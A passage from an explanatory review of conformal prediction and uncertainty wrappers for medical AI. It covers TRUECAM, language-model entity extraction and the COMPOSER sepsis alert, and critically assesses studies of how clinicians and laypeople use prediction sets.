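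Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

1. The developers choose quality factors that may affect the error rate, such as rain or a dirty camera lens.
2. A decision tree uses these factors to divide past cases into groups with similar error rates.
3. The wrapper counts the model's errors in each group on separate calibration cases and computes an upper confidence bound on the group's error rate.
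4. A scope check estimates the probability that the model is working outside its intended conditions, for example because the vehicle is in the wrong country. The wrapper combines this estimate with the bound for the group.

The bound accounts for group size. If the model made no errors on the n calibration cases in a group, the 99% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 2.3% for 200 cases and 8.8% for 50. Two inputs with the same output can therefore get different error limits if they fall into different groups, and an engineer can use the tree to see why.

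The tree also makes the error limit jump abruptly between groups. A pedestrian 14.9 metres from a camera may get a very different limit from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. All five reduced the jumps but were harder to interpret and took longer to run. More fundamentally, the tree can only use the factors someone has chosen. If nobody included dirt on the lens, a dirty lens won't change the stated limit.

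### A medical test on blood cells

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested the wrapper on flow cytometry, a technique that identifies blood cells by the light they scatter and emit as they pass a laser. Doctors use the shares of different cell types to diagnose immune disorders. The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured events (mostly single cells) each. The researchers used 33 donors for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing.

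Four small networks identified lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) and three of their subtypes: B cells, T cells and natural killer cells. The quality factors included the brightness of each marker, how crowded that region of the sample's data was, and whether the network had given similar cells the same label. The researchers also let the error limit depend on the network's answer.

The wrapper's score was the average squared gap between its stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. For natural killer cells, the best combination of factors lowered this score to 0.0043, from 0.0051 with marker brightness alone. The factors based on the rest of the sample brought no improvement for B and T cells, which the networks almost always classified correctly.

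The wrapper then added up the error limits to give a range for each cell type's share of a sample. The ranges tended to be wider where the network's estimate was wrong, and they usually contained the true share. In one sample with high uncertainty, the error was in the human labels rather than the network's answer. In another, the range was too narrow and missed much of a real error by the network. The researchers suspect that the calibration data were less informative than they looked, because cells from the same donor are not independent. The calibration set had 2.3 million events but only 33 donors, so the bounds may be far too tight for a new donor.

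Every sample in the test came from the intended setting, so the test also left out the scope check, which is the part of the wrapper that would have to flag the bladder slide. The test therefore gives no evidence that the wrapper would flag blood from a patient with leukaemia, or any other sample unlike those of healthy donors.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the Fraunhofer wrapper with conformal prediction and an in-model method. The Fraunhofer wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For prediction sets, a combination of the two wrappers adapted best to individual cases and had the best conditional coverage. Gerber and colleagues also cite a 2021 benchmark against deep ensembles, in which the Fraunhofer wrapper was especially useful under poor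 conditions, such as limited training data. The wrapper's developers ran all these comparisons, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Screening out unfamiliar inputs

Some wrappers withhold an answer when the input looks suspicious, as COMPOSER does for unfamiliar patients. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents a general version called SPROUT, which combines nine uncertainty measures and blocks any answer it classifies as a likely error. One measure finds the most similar past cases and checks whether the classifier gives them the same label. Another trains a separate network to compress and rebuild inputs. If that network rebuilds a new input badly, the input is probably unlike its training data.

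Six of the nine measures need the model's training data to set up, and a vendor may refuse to share it. The hospital could use its own records instead, but the measures would then detect patients who are unusual for the hospital, not necessarily for the model. This is still a useful check if the hospital also calibrated on its own patients, because the coverage guarantee applies only to patients like those in the calibration set.

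### TRUECAM and the wrong kind of tumour

TRUECAM distinguishes the two lung cancers in the earlier example using three main components: in-model uncertainty, screening and conformal prediction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, which preceded a June 2026 article in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

The first changes the network so that unlike images stay far apart in its internal representation. If h(x) is that representation, the aim is that any two images satisfy

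L₁ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where ‖ ‖ means distance, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The left-hand inequality addresses the output-only limit directly, because it prevents two very different images from having the same representation. A Gaussian process then replaces the network's final layer. This is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an input gets further from the training data.

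The second component discards uninformative parts of a slide. Software cuts each slide into small tiles, many of which show normal tissue or dead cells that look alike in both cancers. For the main network, Zhang and colleagues removed about two-thirds of the training tiles and retrained it on the rest. The third component is split conformal prediction with the 1 − p(y) score. If the prediction set contains both cancers, the system gives no answer and the case goes to a pathologist.

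The lung slides came from two US collections of 941 and 1,306 slides. In the first collection, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 patients for calibration and 89 for testing. Without TRUECAM, the main network misclassified about 14 of the 89 test patients. With TRUECAM and a 95% target, it misclassified fewer than four and referred about 15 to a pathologist.

To test unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues added slides from 631 patients with other cancers, most of them bladder tumours. When these patients made up half the cases and TRUECAM did not screen them out, coverage was 47.8% instead of 95%. Simple arithmetic explains nearly all of this drop. A set that can contain only lung cancers never includes the right label for a bladder tumour, so coverage is

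0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 0% = 47.5%.

No threshold could fix this, so the system has to reject such slides before it classifies them. TRUECAM's screening score rated a randomly chosen non-lung case as more suspicious than a lung case 94.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the unmodified network. Both scores are based on the networks' output probabilities, averaged over the tiles of a slide. So even the unmodified network's output contained a good deal of information about unfamiliar tissue, which the prediction sets did not use.

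At its strictest setting, TRUECAM's screen caught 99% of the non-lung cases but also rejected 39% of the lung cases. TRUECAM therefore uses a looser screen and makes its prediction sets more conservative to allow for the unfamiliar slides that get through. Coverage then stayed close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures. Zhang and colleagues warn that kinds of input they did not test could still pass the screen. They also did not test how pathologists would handle the referred cases.

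The preprint describes TRUECAM as a "versatile wrapper" and model-agnostic, but this is only loosely true. It worked with five networks of different designs, but the researchers changed or retrained part of each one. They trained the main network from scratch with altered layers. For two large pathology models, UNI and CONCH, they left the image encoder unchanged and trained a new classifier on top of it. Only the conformal step works on a finished model without changing it, so a hospital could not add the rest of TRUECAM to a product whose model it cannot alter.

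### Language models behind an interface

Hospitals often use large language models through a vendor's interface, without access to the model itself. The wrapper then receives only text and needs a number that indicates how likely the text is to be wrong. Some interfaces report the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer.

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, used token probabilities to check facts that language models had extracted from medical documents, such as drug names or findings on chest X-rays. Each item's confidence is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which drops sharply if one token is doubtful. For example, tokens at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 give a confidence of 0.83. To limit the share of accepted items that are wrong, the wrapper accepts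 only items above a cut-off and sends the rest to a person.

They tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, both released in 2025, on 100 X-ray reports that physicians had annotated:

| Error limit | GPT-4.1: items rejected | Accepted items correct | Llama 4: items rejected | Accepted items correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| 10% | 59.3% | 87.6% | 19.6% | 87.0% |
| 15% | 41.7% | 84.9% | 0.2% | 84.9% |
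| 20% | 6.8% | 80.5% | 0.2% | 84.9% |

At the 10% error limit, at least 90% of accepted items should have been correct, but both models fell short. The paper calls the limit guaranteed, but its procedure does not ensure it. Shrestha and Kim chose the lowest cut-off at which the observed error rate on the calibration items was within the limit, with no allowance for chance. A guarantee would require something like the upper confidence bound in the Fraunhofer wrapper. Shrestha and Kim also split the data by item instead of by report, so items from the same report could appear in both the calibration and test data. Performance on new reports could be worse.

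The token probabilities were too high on the X-ray reports, where a model might record a finding as definitely present when the radiologist had written that it could not be excluded. At the 10% limit with a separate cut-off for each type of finding, the wrapper rejected every item that the models had labelled as uncertain. On 1,000 US drug labels, GPT-4.1's probabilities were mostly too low, and 97.7% of its items were correct according to a second language model. But in the section on use in children, only 74.3% were correct and the probabilities were too high. A hospital would therefore need to calibrate separately for each type of document, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

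A wrapper that uses token probabilities also sees only the model's output. These probabilities measure how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely the words are to be true. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) instead bases its conformal scores on a language model's internal representations, so a hospital can use the method only if it has access to them.

Shrestha and Kim note that some leading models don't provide token probabilities. A hospital using one of these models can instead ask it to state its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Either number can serve as a nonconformity score. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree perfectly, and the wrapper will treat the mistake like a correct answer.

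## Do people decide better when they are shown the uncertainty?

People sometimes decide better when they see a model's uncertainty, but the benefit depends on the task and on what they would see otherwise. In one randomised trial, members of the public labelled photographs and text more accurately with conformal prediction sets than with fixed lists of three suggestions. In another experiment, prediction sets helped with distorted images but not with ordinary ones. Doctors who used a language model trained to point out missing evidence became better at recognising doubtful cases, but their diagnoses were hardly more accurate.

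### What a prediction set leaves out

The standard way to choose a treatment under uncertainty is to weight each possible result by its probability. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) use the example of a chest X-ray with four possible findings. They give each action a score from 0 to 10, depending on what the patient really has:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
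|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity (a cloudy area) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a patient's prediction set contains "normal" and "pneumonia", and one of them is right. If the chance of normal lungs is 70%, taking no action has the best expected score, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, compared with 4.9 for more tests and 4.4 for antibiotics. If the chance is only 30%, antibiotics are best, with an expected score of 7.6. The prediction set is the same in both cases, so a doctor who sees only the set can't tell which action is better on average.

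Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that there is no well-defined best way to use a prediction set. A doctor who has calibrated probabilities and knows how harmful each mistake would be can work out the best choice, but a set does not show which of its labels are more likely. In principle, the doctor could estimate these probabilities from past cases. If 80 of the last 100 patients with the same set had normal lungs, the next such patient has about an 80% chance of normal lungs. But four conditions allow 16 different sets, and nine types of colon tissue allow 512, so many sets would have few past cases.

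Without such records, people have to work out for themselves how to use a prediction set, and Hullman and colleagues describe several ways they might do so. Some people form their own opinion first and then check whether the set includes it, while others consider only the labels in the set. Someone might also mistake 95% coverage, which is an average over all sets, for the chance that this particular set contains the right label, and divide that 95% among the conditions in the set according to how common each one is. Suppose three conditions affect a half, a third and a sixth of patients, and the set contains the two rarer ones. This person would give those two probabilities of 63% and 32%, and the most common condition only 5%.

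In an interview study that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians said they would check that a prediction set did not contain a condition that made a drug dangerous, or keep a patient in hospital because the set contained a critical condition. Doctors can use sets in these ways without picking one label, but the sets must reliably include the dangerous condition when the patient has it, which the marginal guarantee does not ensure.

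Calibrated probabilities can also mislead a doctor who has information the model lacks. If the model uses only the X-ray, its probability is calibrated for patients with similar X-rays, not for those the doctor can see are also struggling to breathe.

### A rule for cautious decisions

Kiyani and colleagues argue that prediction sets suit people who care more about avoiding bad results than about the average. Their rule is to choose the action whose lowest score across the labels in the set is highest. For the set with "normal" and "pneumonia", the lowest scores are 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more tests, so the choice is more tests. If those two conditions are the only possibilities, ordering more tests is the only action certain to score at least 4, but it never has the best expected score, whatever the probabilities.

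Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule has a better worst case for someone who knows only the prediction sets and their coverage rate, provided that rate is above 50%. Suppose, too, that a hospital promises each patient a minimum score, and wants the average promised score to be as high as possible while the promises hold for at least 90% of patients. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that even if the hospital knew every probability exactly, it could do no better than to apply this rule to well-designed sets.

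However, the sets must be designed with the scores in mind. An ordinary wrapper treats a label missing from the set the same way whether the mistake would be harmless or fatal. The researchers' wrapper gives more coverage to patients whose promised score it lowers only slightly by doing so, and less to others, while keeping the overall coverage rate at its target.

The test used a public collection of chest X-rays and involved no doctors. Choosing the action with the best expected score, based on a calibrated classifier, gave the highest average score but meant no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The cautious rule, with a 98% coverage target, reduced that figure to below 10% and lowered the average score by less than 5%. The contrast depends partly on the score assigned to each outcome. Missing an infection scores only 10 points less than the best action. If a hospital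 considered a missed infection much worse and set its score at −50, choosing by expected score would also lead to treatment or tests more often.

The cautious rule also works for intervals. Suppose, as before, that a missed low in blood glucose does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment, and that the glucose model's errors follow a bell curve with a 90% margin of 22 mg/dL. A forecast of 90 has an interval of 68 to 112. Because the interval includes values below 70, the cautious rule leads to treatment. But the chance of a low is only about 7%, and treatment is better on average only when that chance is above 10%. The cautious rule and the comparison of average harm give different answers for forecasts between about 87 and 92. Both lead to treatment below that range and to waiting above it.

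A weakness of the cautious rule is that it depends on which labels are in the set, not on how likely they are. Adding "pneumonia" to a set that contained only "normal" changes the choice from no action to more tests, whether the chance of pneumonia is 30% or 3%. Conditions outside the set also have no effect on the choice. The guaranteed scores hold for 90% of patients overall, but not necessarily for 90% of those with COVID-19 or of those who receive no treatment. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for such groups to future work.

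### A trial in which prediction sets helped

These results describe how an ideal decision maker would use a set. To find out what ordinary people do with one, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They recruited 450 people online and assigned each to one of three tasks:

- naming the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, from 20 options
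- choosing the emotion in a comment from the website Reddit, from 10 options
- deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a politician or a sports team, from 20 options

In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to have the same coverage as the lists of three, and told participants the coverage rate. Neither display showed probabilities or the model's ranking of the labels. Everyone practised on 20 examples, saw the right answer after each response, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

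The table shows the results. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy typically varies among participants. An effect of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

| | Photographs | Comments | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of the lists of three | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
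| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect of conformal sets compared with lists of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Effect of conformal sets compared with no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of lists of three compared with no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three in every task, even though the sets contained the right answer slightly less often. For the comments, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. People were also clearly faster with the sets on the names, but the differences in speed in the other two tasks could be due to chance.

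Cresswell and colleagues departed from their registered plan by replacing a collection of Twitter posts, because many were not in English, and by using a simpler statistical test. The test was also one-sided, meaning that it tested only for an improvement. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value for the advantage over lists of three, to about 0.04 for the comments, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

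Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. They could have helped because they were shorter on average, or because their size showed people when the model was unsure, but the trial can't separate these explanations. In a follow-up with 50 new participants, the researchers made the sets for the comments longer without changing the coverage target. The average size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 and accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because there were fewer single-label sets. The drop in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

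The quality of the model mattered more. In another follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues used a weaker network whose first choice was right for only 61.1% of the photographs, and coverage was lower for both displays. People were much less accurate with the weaker network's conformal sets than with the original network's, but their accuracy with the lists of three changed less.

### An experiment with mixed results

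*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a less consistent benefit. In the experiment, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They saw either no predictions, the network's most probable label, its ten most probable labels, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. The displays with one or ten labels also showed the network's confidence in each label.

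Four of the 16 images were ordinary. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to the other 12, which made them unfamiliar to the network. On ordinary images, people were less accurate with conformal sets than with the network's most probable labels. On the distorted images, conformal sets gave some advantage, especially when the sets were short.

The participants did not seem to notice that advantage. When asked how much they would pay to keep their display if they repeated the study, they gave roughly equal amounts for each kind and, if anything, undervalued the conformal sets. In an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues describe, people trusted conformal sets more than single predictions and found them more useful, but with 15 participants per group, the study was too small to show whether people were also more accurate with them. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on staff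 opinions to decide whether a display works.

### Why the two experiments differ

Zhang and colleagues compared conformal sets with stronger alternatives than Cresswell and colleagues did. For ordinary images, the list of ten labels contained the right one 97.9% of the time, compared with about 95% for the conformal sets. The confidence scores were also well calibrated on those images, and they showed the labels' relative probabilities, which conformal sets omit. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the displays had nearly equal coverage and none included confidence scores.

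The choice of images mattered too. Cresswell and colleagues drew their examples at random, so participants saw many single-label sets, which are the most useful kind. Zhang and colleagues chose images to balance short sets against long ones. Their task had 1,000 categories, and about one in six of the ordinary images they could choose from had a set of more than 15 labels, which takes far more effort to read than a set of two or three.

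Distorting the images removed much of the competing displays' advantage, because the network's most probable labels were wrong more often and its confidence scores became less reliable. The conformal sets grew longer and still covered the correct label often, although this was no longer guaranteed. Their good coverage was partly luck, since sets in other studies of changed data did not grow enough. The experiment shows that people can benefit from sets that keep their coverage on unfamiliar images, but it does not show that sets will usually do so.

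### Coverage is not the user's accuracy

A set that contains the right answer helps only if the user picks that answer. In general,

user's accuracy = coverage × share right when the set contains the answer + (1 − coverage) × share right when it does not.

For the Reddit comments, the conformal sets contained the right emotion 91.8% of the time, but people chose it only 59.1% of the time. Even if all their correct choices came from cases where the set contained the right emotion, they would have chosen correctly in only 64% of those cases.

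They were also less accurate than the model alone, whose first choice was right 67.2% of the time. The same was true for the names. People outperformed the model only on the photographs, where they did so even without help. The comparison on the comments may favour the model, because it had trained on other comments from the same collection and may have learned the habits of the people who labelled them.

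Allowing users to choose only answers from the prediction set can bring their accuracy closer to coverage. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled images more accurately under this restriction. But it also prevents their accuracy from exceeding the coverage rate. With 90% coverage, a doctor could not give the right diagnosis to one patient in ten, even when it was obvious.

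When Cresswell and colleagues let people choose freely, people picked an answer from the conformal set about as often as the stated coverage rate (92% of the time for the comments, for example). People given lists of three chose from them slightly too often for the photographs and comments. The researchers suggest that varying set sizes may help people judge when to trust a set. But the match between the two rates does not show that people rejected the sets that lacked the correct answer.

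Accuracy is an incomplete measure of how good a decision is. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who acts on a suspected melanoma that turns out to be psoriasis, which is far less dangerous. If melanoma was the more likely diagnosis given the photograph, the doctor decided well but was unlucky. Acting could be right even if melanoma was less likely, because missing a melanoma does much more harm than acting on a false alarm. Both experiments counted correct labels and treated most mistakes as equally serious, so they cannot show whether prediction sets would lead to better treatment.

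### Equal coverage can help some groups more

Prediction sets with the same coverage for two groups of patients can still help doctors much more with one group than with the other. Suppose coverage is 90% for both groups, but each set contains one label for the first group and three for the second. Suppose also that doctors always choose from the set, and that when a three-label set contains the right label, they pick it 60% of the time. Their accuracy is then 90% for the first group and 0.9 × 60% = 54% for the second. If their accuracy would have been 50% for both groups without the sets, the sets add 40 percentage points for the first group and 4 for the second.

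Calibrating each group separately does not solve this problem and may make it worse. The second group usually gets longer sets, which raises its coverage but gives doctors more labels to choose from. The doctors' accuracy may rise or fall, depending on how well they choose from longer sets.

The photograph task gave some evidence that conformal sets help people with some objects and hinder them with others. People who saw the network's sets tended to do worse than people with no help on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, which the network often got wrong. The sets tended to improve people's accuracy on backpacks, candles and sandals, where the network was better than people. Cresswell and colleagues warn that a model's bias against some groups could affect decisions in the same way, even when a person makes them.

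This evidence is indirect. The groups were kinds of object rather than kinds of patient, and the researchers had not planned the analysis or tested whether the differences were significant. Coverage probably also varied between objects, so the results don't isolate the effect of longer sets. Coverage figures alone can't show whether a display is fair, so a hospital would have to measure its doctors' accuracy with and without the display, separately for each group.

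### Tests with clinicians

The participants in both experiments were members of the public. Medical studies often test the uncertainty estimate without testing what doctors do with it. For example, *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures meningiomas, the most common tumours that start in or around the brain. Doctors follow these tumours with repeated MRI scans, and treatment can depend on whether the tumour has grown or only the measurement has varied.

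Guennoun and colleagues' system combines five networks and gives each tumour volume a 95% interval, so the uncertainty comes from the model itself rather than a wrapper. The intervals contained the reference volume for 93% of 68 scans at the University of California, San Francisco, but for only 73% of 353 patients at Duke University. The researchers present four patients whose tumours they followed over time. They treat a change beyond the interval as real, and overlapping intervals as a sign of stable disease. The conclusions agreed with radiologists' assessments, but four chosen examples can't show how often the method would be right. The researchers say the method's effect on clinical decisions was beyond the scope of their study.

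Comparing intervals in this way can also hide real growth. Suppose each measured volume has a 95% margin of error of 1 cubic centimetre (cm³), and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The two intervals stop overlapping only when the measured volumes differ by more than 2 cm³. But if the tumour has not changed, they will differ by more than 1.4 cm³ only 5% of the time. A doctor who waits for the intervals to separate would call the tumour stable after a measured growth of 1.8 cm³, although measurement error alone would rarely produce a difference that large. An interval for the change in volume would suit this decision better.

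In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their system, ConfiDx, with doctors. ConfiDx is a language model trained to judge whether a patient's notes contain enough evidence to meet the official criteria for a diagnosis. If they don't, it states that the diagnosis is uncertain and explains what is missing. ConfiDx is not a wrapper, and it gives no coverage guarantee.

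The test of ConfiDx used 200 hospital notes about diseases absent from its training data. The notes came from a collection in which the researchers had removed some of the evidence from about half the notes. Doctors first made a diagnosis, and ConfiDx received it along with the notes. The doctors then saw its response and could reconsider. With this help, one pair of specialists, from hepatology and emergency medicine, did 10.7% better at recognising uncertain cases and 26.3% better at explaining the uncertainty, but their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate.

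The pair's first diagnosis was right for 162 of the 200 patients. ConfiDx disagreed with 14 of these correct diagnoses and with 28 of the 38 wrong ones. The doctors were wrong in 67% of the cases where it disagreed (28 of 42), compared with 6% of those where it agreed (10 of 158). Disagreement was a strong warning, but the doctors still had to find the right answer. ConfiDx was of limited help with that, because without a doctor's diagnosis to start from, its versions were right for only 26% to 29% of the notes in this collection.

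Some of the improvement may have come from seeing each case a second time, which the doctors did when they used ConfiDx. The researchers also created the gaps in evidence by altering the notes, and they had trained ConfiDx on notes altered in the same way. The reported gains come from one pair of specialists who answered jointly, so the study can't show how much other doctors would benefit.

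## What has happened where hospitals have used these methods?

Few hospitals have used conformal methods in live care. The best-documented case is COMPOSER, a sepsis-alert system at the University of California San Diego. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early antibiotics improve survival. After two emergency departments there switched the alert on, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4% without it. The study had no randomized or concurrent control group, and it did not test the conformal part separately.

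### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

COMPOSER uses vital signs, laboratory results and other records to estimate every hour whether a patient will soon develop sepsis. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how it works. It first reduces the influence of old measurements by multiplying each one by

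2 × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−α² × t/24))),

where t is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number learned in training. If α is 1, a fresh value keeps its full weight and a day-old value counts for 54%. A neural network called the encoder then condenses the measurements into a list of 40 numbers.

The conformal module compares this list with two stored collections, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients. It measures how closely the new list resembles each stored one, adds up the resemblances, and reverses the sign to get a nonconformity score. It scores every stored case the same way. If more than 5% of the cases in either collection have scores at least as high as the new patient's, COMPOSER calculates a sepsis risk. With 1,000 stored septic cases, for example, at least 51 would have to be at least as unusual as the new patient. If neither collection meets this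 threshold, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate".

The module therefore screens inputs, as part of TRUECAM does. A patient whose input passes gets an ordinary risk score with no interval or prediction set. The module works on the encoder's internal representation, so it isn't a wrapper and a hospital could not add it to a sealed product.

The 5% threshold doesn't guarantee that the module will accept 95% of septic patients. That guarantee would require the stored cases to be exchangeable with new ones, but the developers selected the stored cases from the training data by setting limits on missing data and prediction error. They chose the limits that gave the best results, with more emphasis on catching sepsis than on avoiding false alarms. Ordinary patients can look unusual compared with cases selected this way. In the validation, the module rejected between 6.5% and 13.9% of the hourly records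 from septic patients, depending on the group.

### The 2021 validation

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at UCSD and Emory University. Of more than 6 million hourly records, the module marked about 20% of the non-septic ones and 8% of the septic ones as indeterminate. It marked every septic record as indeterminate for only 1.1% of septic patients in the median group.

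The main result was 77–85% fewer false alarms than baseline models. The table shows the comparisons that produced this range and a less favourable comparison from UCSD's emergency department. The baseline network is a simple neural network with the same number of inputs, and the commercial alert is made by Epic, a health records company.

| Patients | Compared with | False alarms per patient-hour: other model | COMPOSER | Correct alarms: other model | COMPOSER |
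|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory intensive care | Baseline network | 0.296 | 0.043 | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Emory emergency | Baseline network | 0.172 | 0.038 | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| UCSD intensive care | Commercial alert | 0.132 | 0.029 | 31.2% | 35.5% |
| UCSD emergency | Commercial alert | 0.050 | 0.047 | 35.9% | 20.8% |

The Emory figures are hard to reconcile. If both models caught a similar number of septic patients in intensive care, and the baseline network raised seven times as many false alarms, fewer than 5% of its alarms should have been correct, not the reported 23%.

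In the UCSD emergency department, where COMPOSER later went live, it had almost no advantage over the commercial alert in false alarms, and a smaller share of its alarms were correct. But it raised the alarm earlier, typically 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for the commercial alert.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the conformal module, because COMPOSER also differs from the baseline network in its design, its training and how it treats old measurements. The module rejected roughly a quarter of non-septic hours in intensive care, so if false alarms were spread evenly over those hours, it would have removed only about a quarter of them. It may have removed more, since its developers chose the stored cases partly to avoid prediction errors. Measuring the module's effect would require running the same model without it and counting the alarms.

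### After the alert went live

Before launch, UCSD ran COMPOSER in a silent trial, using live patient data but hiding the output from staff. Gabriel Wardi, one of its developers, says in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* that the team spent nine months examining where the model did well and where it went wrong, then adjusted it.

The alert went live on 7 December 2022. It appeared when a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, and it listed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that she would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two each, and chose to notify a doctor in more than half of cases.

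In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the sepsis alert was launched with 1,152 from the five months after. They fitted a statistical model to the earlier months to predict what would have happened without the alert, allowing for season, COVID-19, patients' other illnesses and how busy the departments were.

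| Outcome | Before launch | Expected without the alert (95% interval) | Observed after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3–84.4%) | 84.6% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2%) | 31.8% |

The difference in mortality amounts to 22 more survivors in five months. More than half of the 1.9-point difference comes from the prediction that mortality would have risen from 10.3% to 11.4%. That prediction is plausible because the months after launch were mostly winter, when sepsis outcomes are worse. But the observed drop from 10.3% to 9.5% is small enough to be due to chance, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

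Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little access to other care. The change at the other, a specialist referral hospital, was not significant. The study had no control group from the same months because both departments used the alert.

The alert could also have changed who counted as septic. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so an alert that prompted more of both could have added milder cases. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before launch and 7.9 after. If the extra 110 or so patients were mild cases who would have survived anyway, mortality among the rest was about 10.5%, close to the earlier rate. However, the increase may be seasonal, and organ-damage scores and blood lactate were no lower after launch, which is evidence against the addition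 of milder cases.

Boussina and colleagues suggest a plausible way the alert could have saved lives. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse responded to the alert by choosing to notify a doctor. For one example patient, their model predicted 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse made that choice and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses probably called a doctor for the patients who looked most obviously infected, and doctors would have treated those patients sooner anyway.

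The study did not examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it can't show how many received unnecessary antibiotics.

### What the conformal module contributed

Boussina and colleagues credit the conformal module with greatly reducing false alarms, citing the earlier validation. Neither study compared COMPOSER with a version without the module, so any effect on mortality could have come from the risk score, the nurses' new routine, staff training or greater awareness of sepsis.

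COMPOSER can be roughly compared with other sepsis alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies that reported mortality and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% interval 9% to 29%). The estimated reduction for COMPOSER was 17%. An alert without the module might have done as well, but the patients and study designs differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the module is useless.

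It is also unclear what a nurse should do when the model labels a patient indeterminate. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that users may see no obvious difference between such a case and a low score. They suggest tailoring the advice to the case, such as ordering more tests when many measurements are missing. The live alert appeared only for scores above the threshold. If nurses received no separate message, they could not distinguish "low risk" from "unable to judge".

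### Adding a language model

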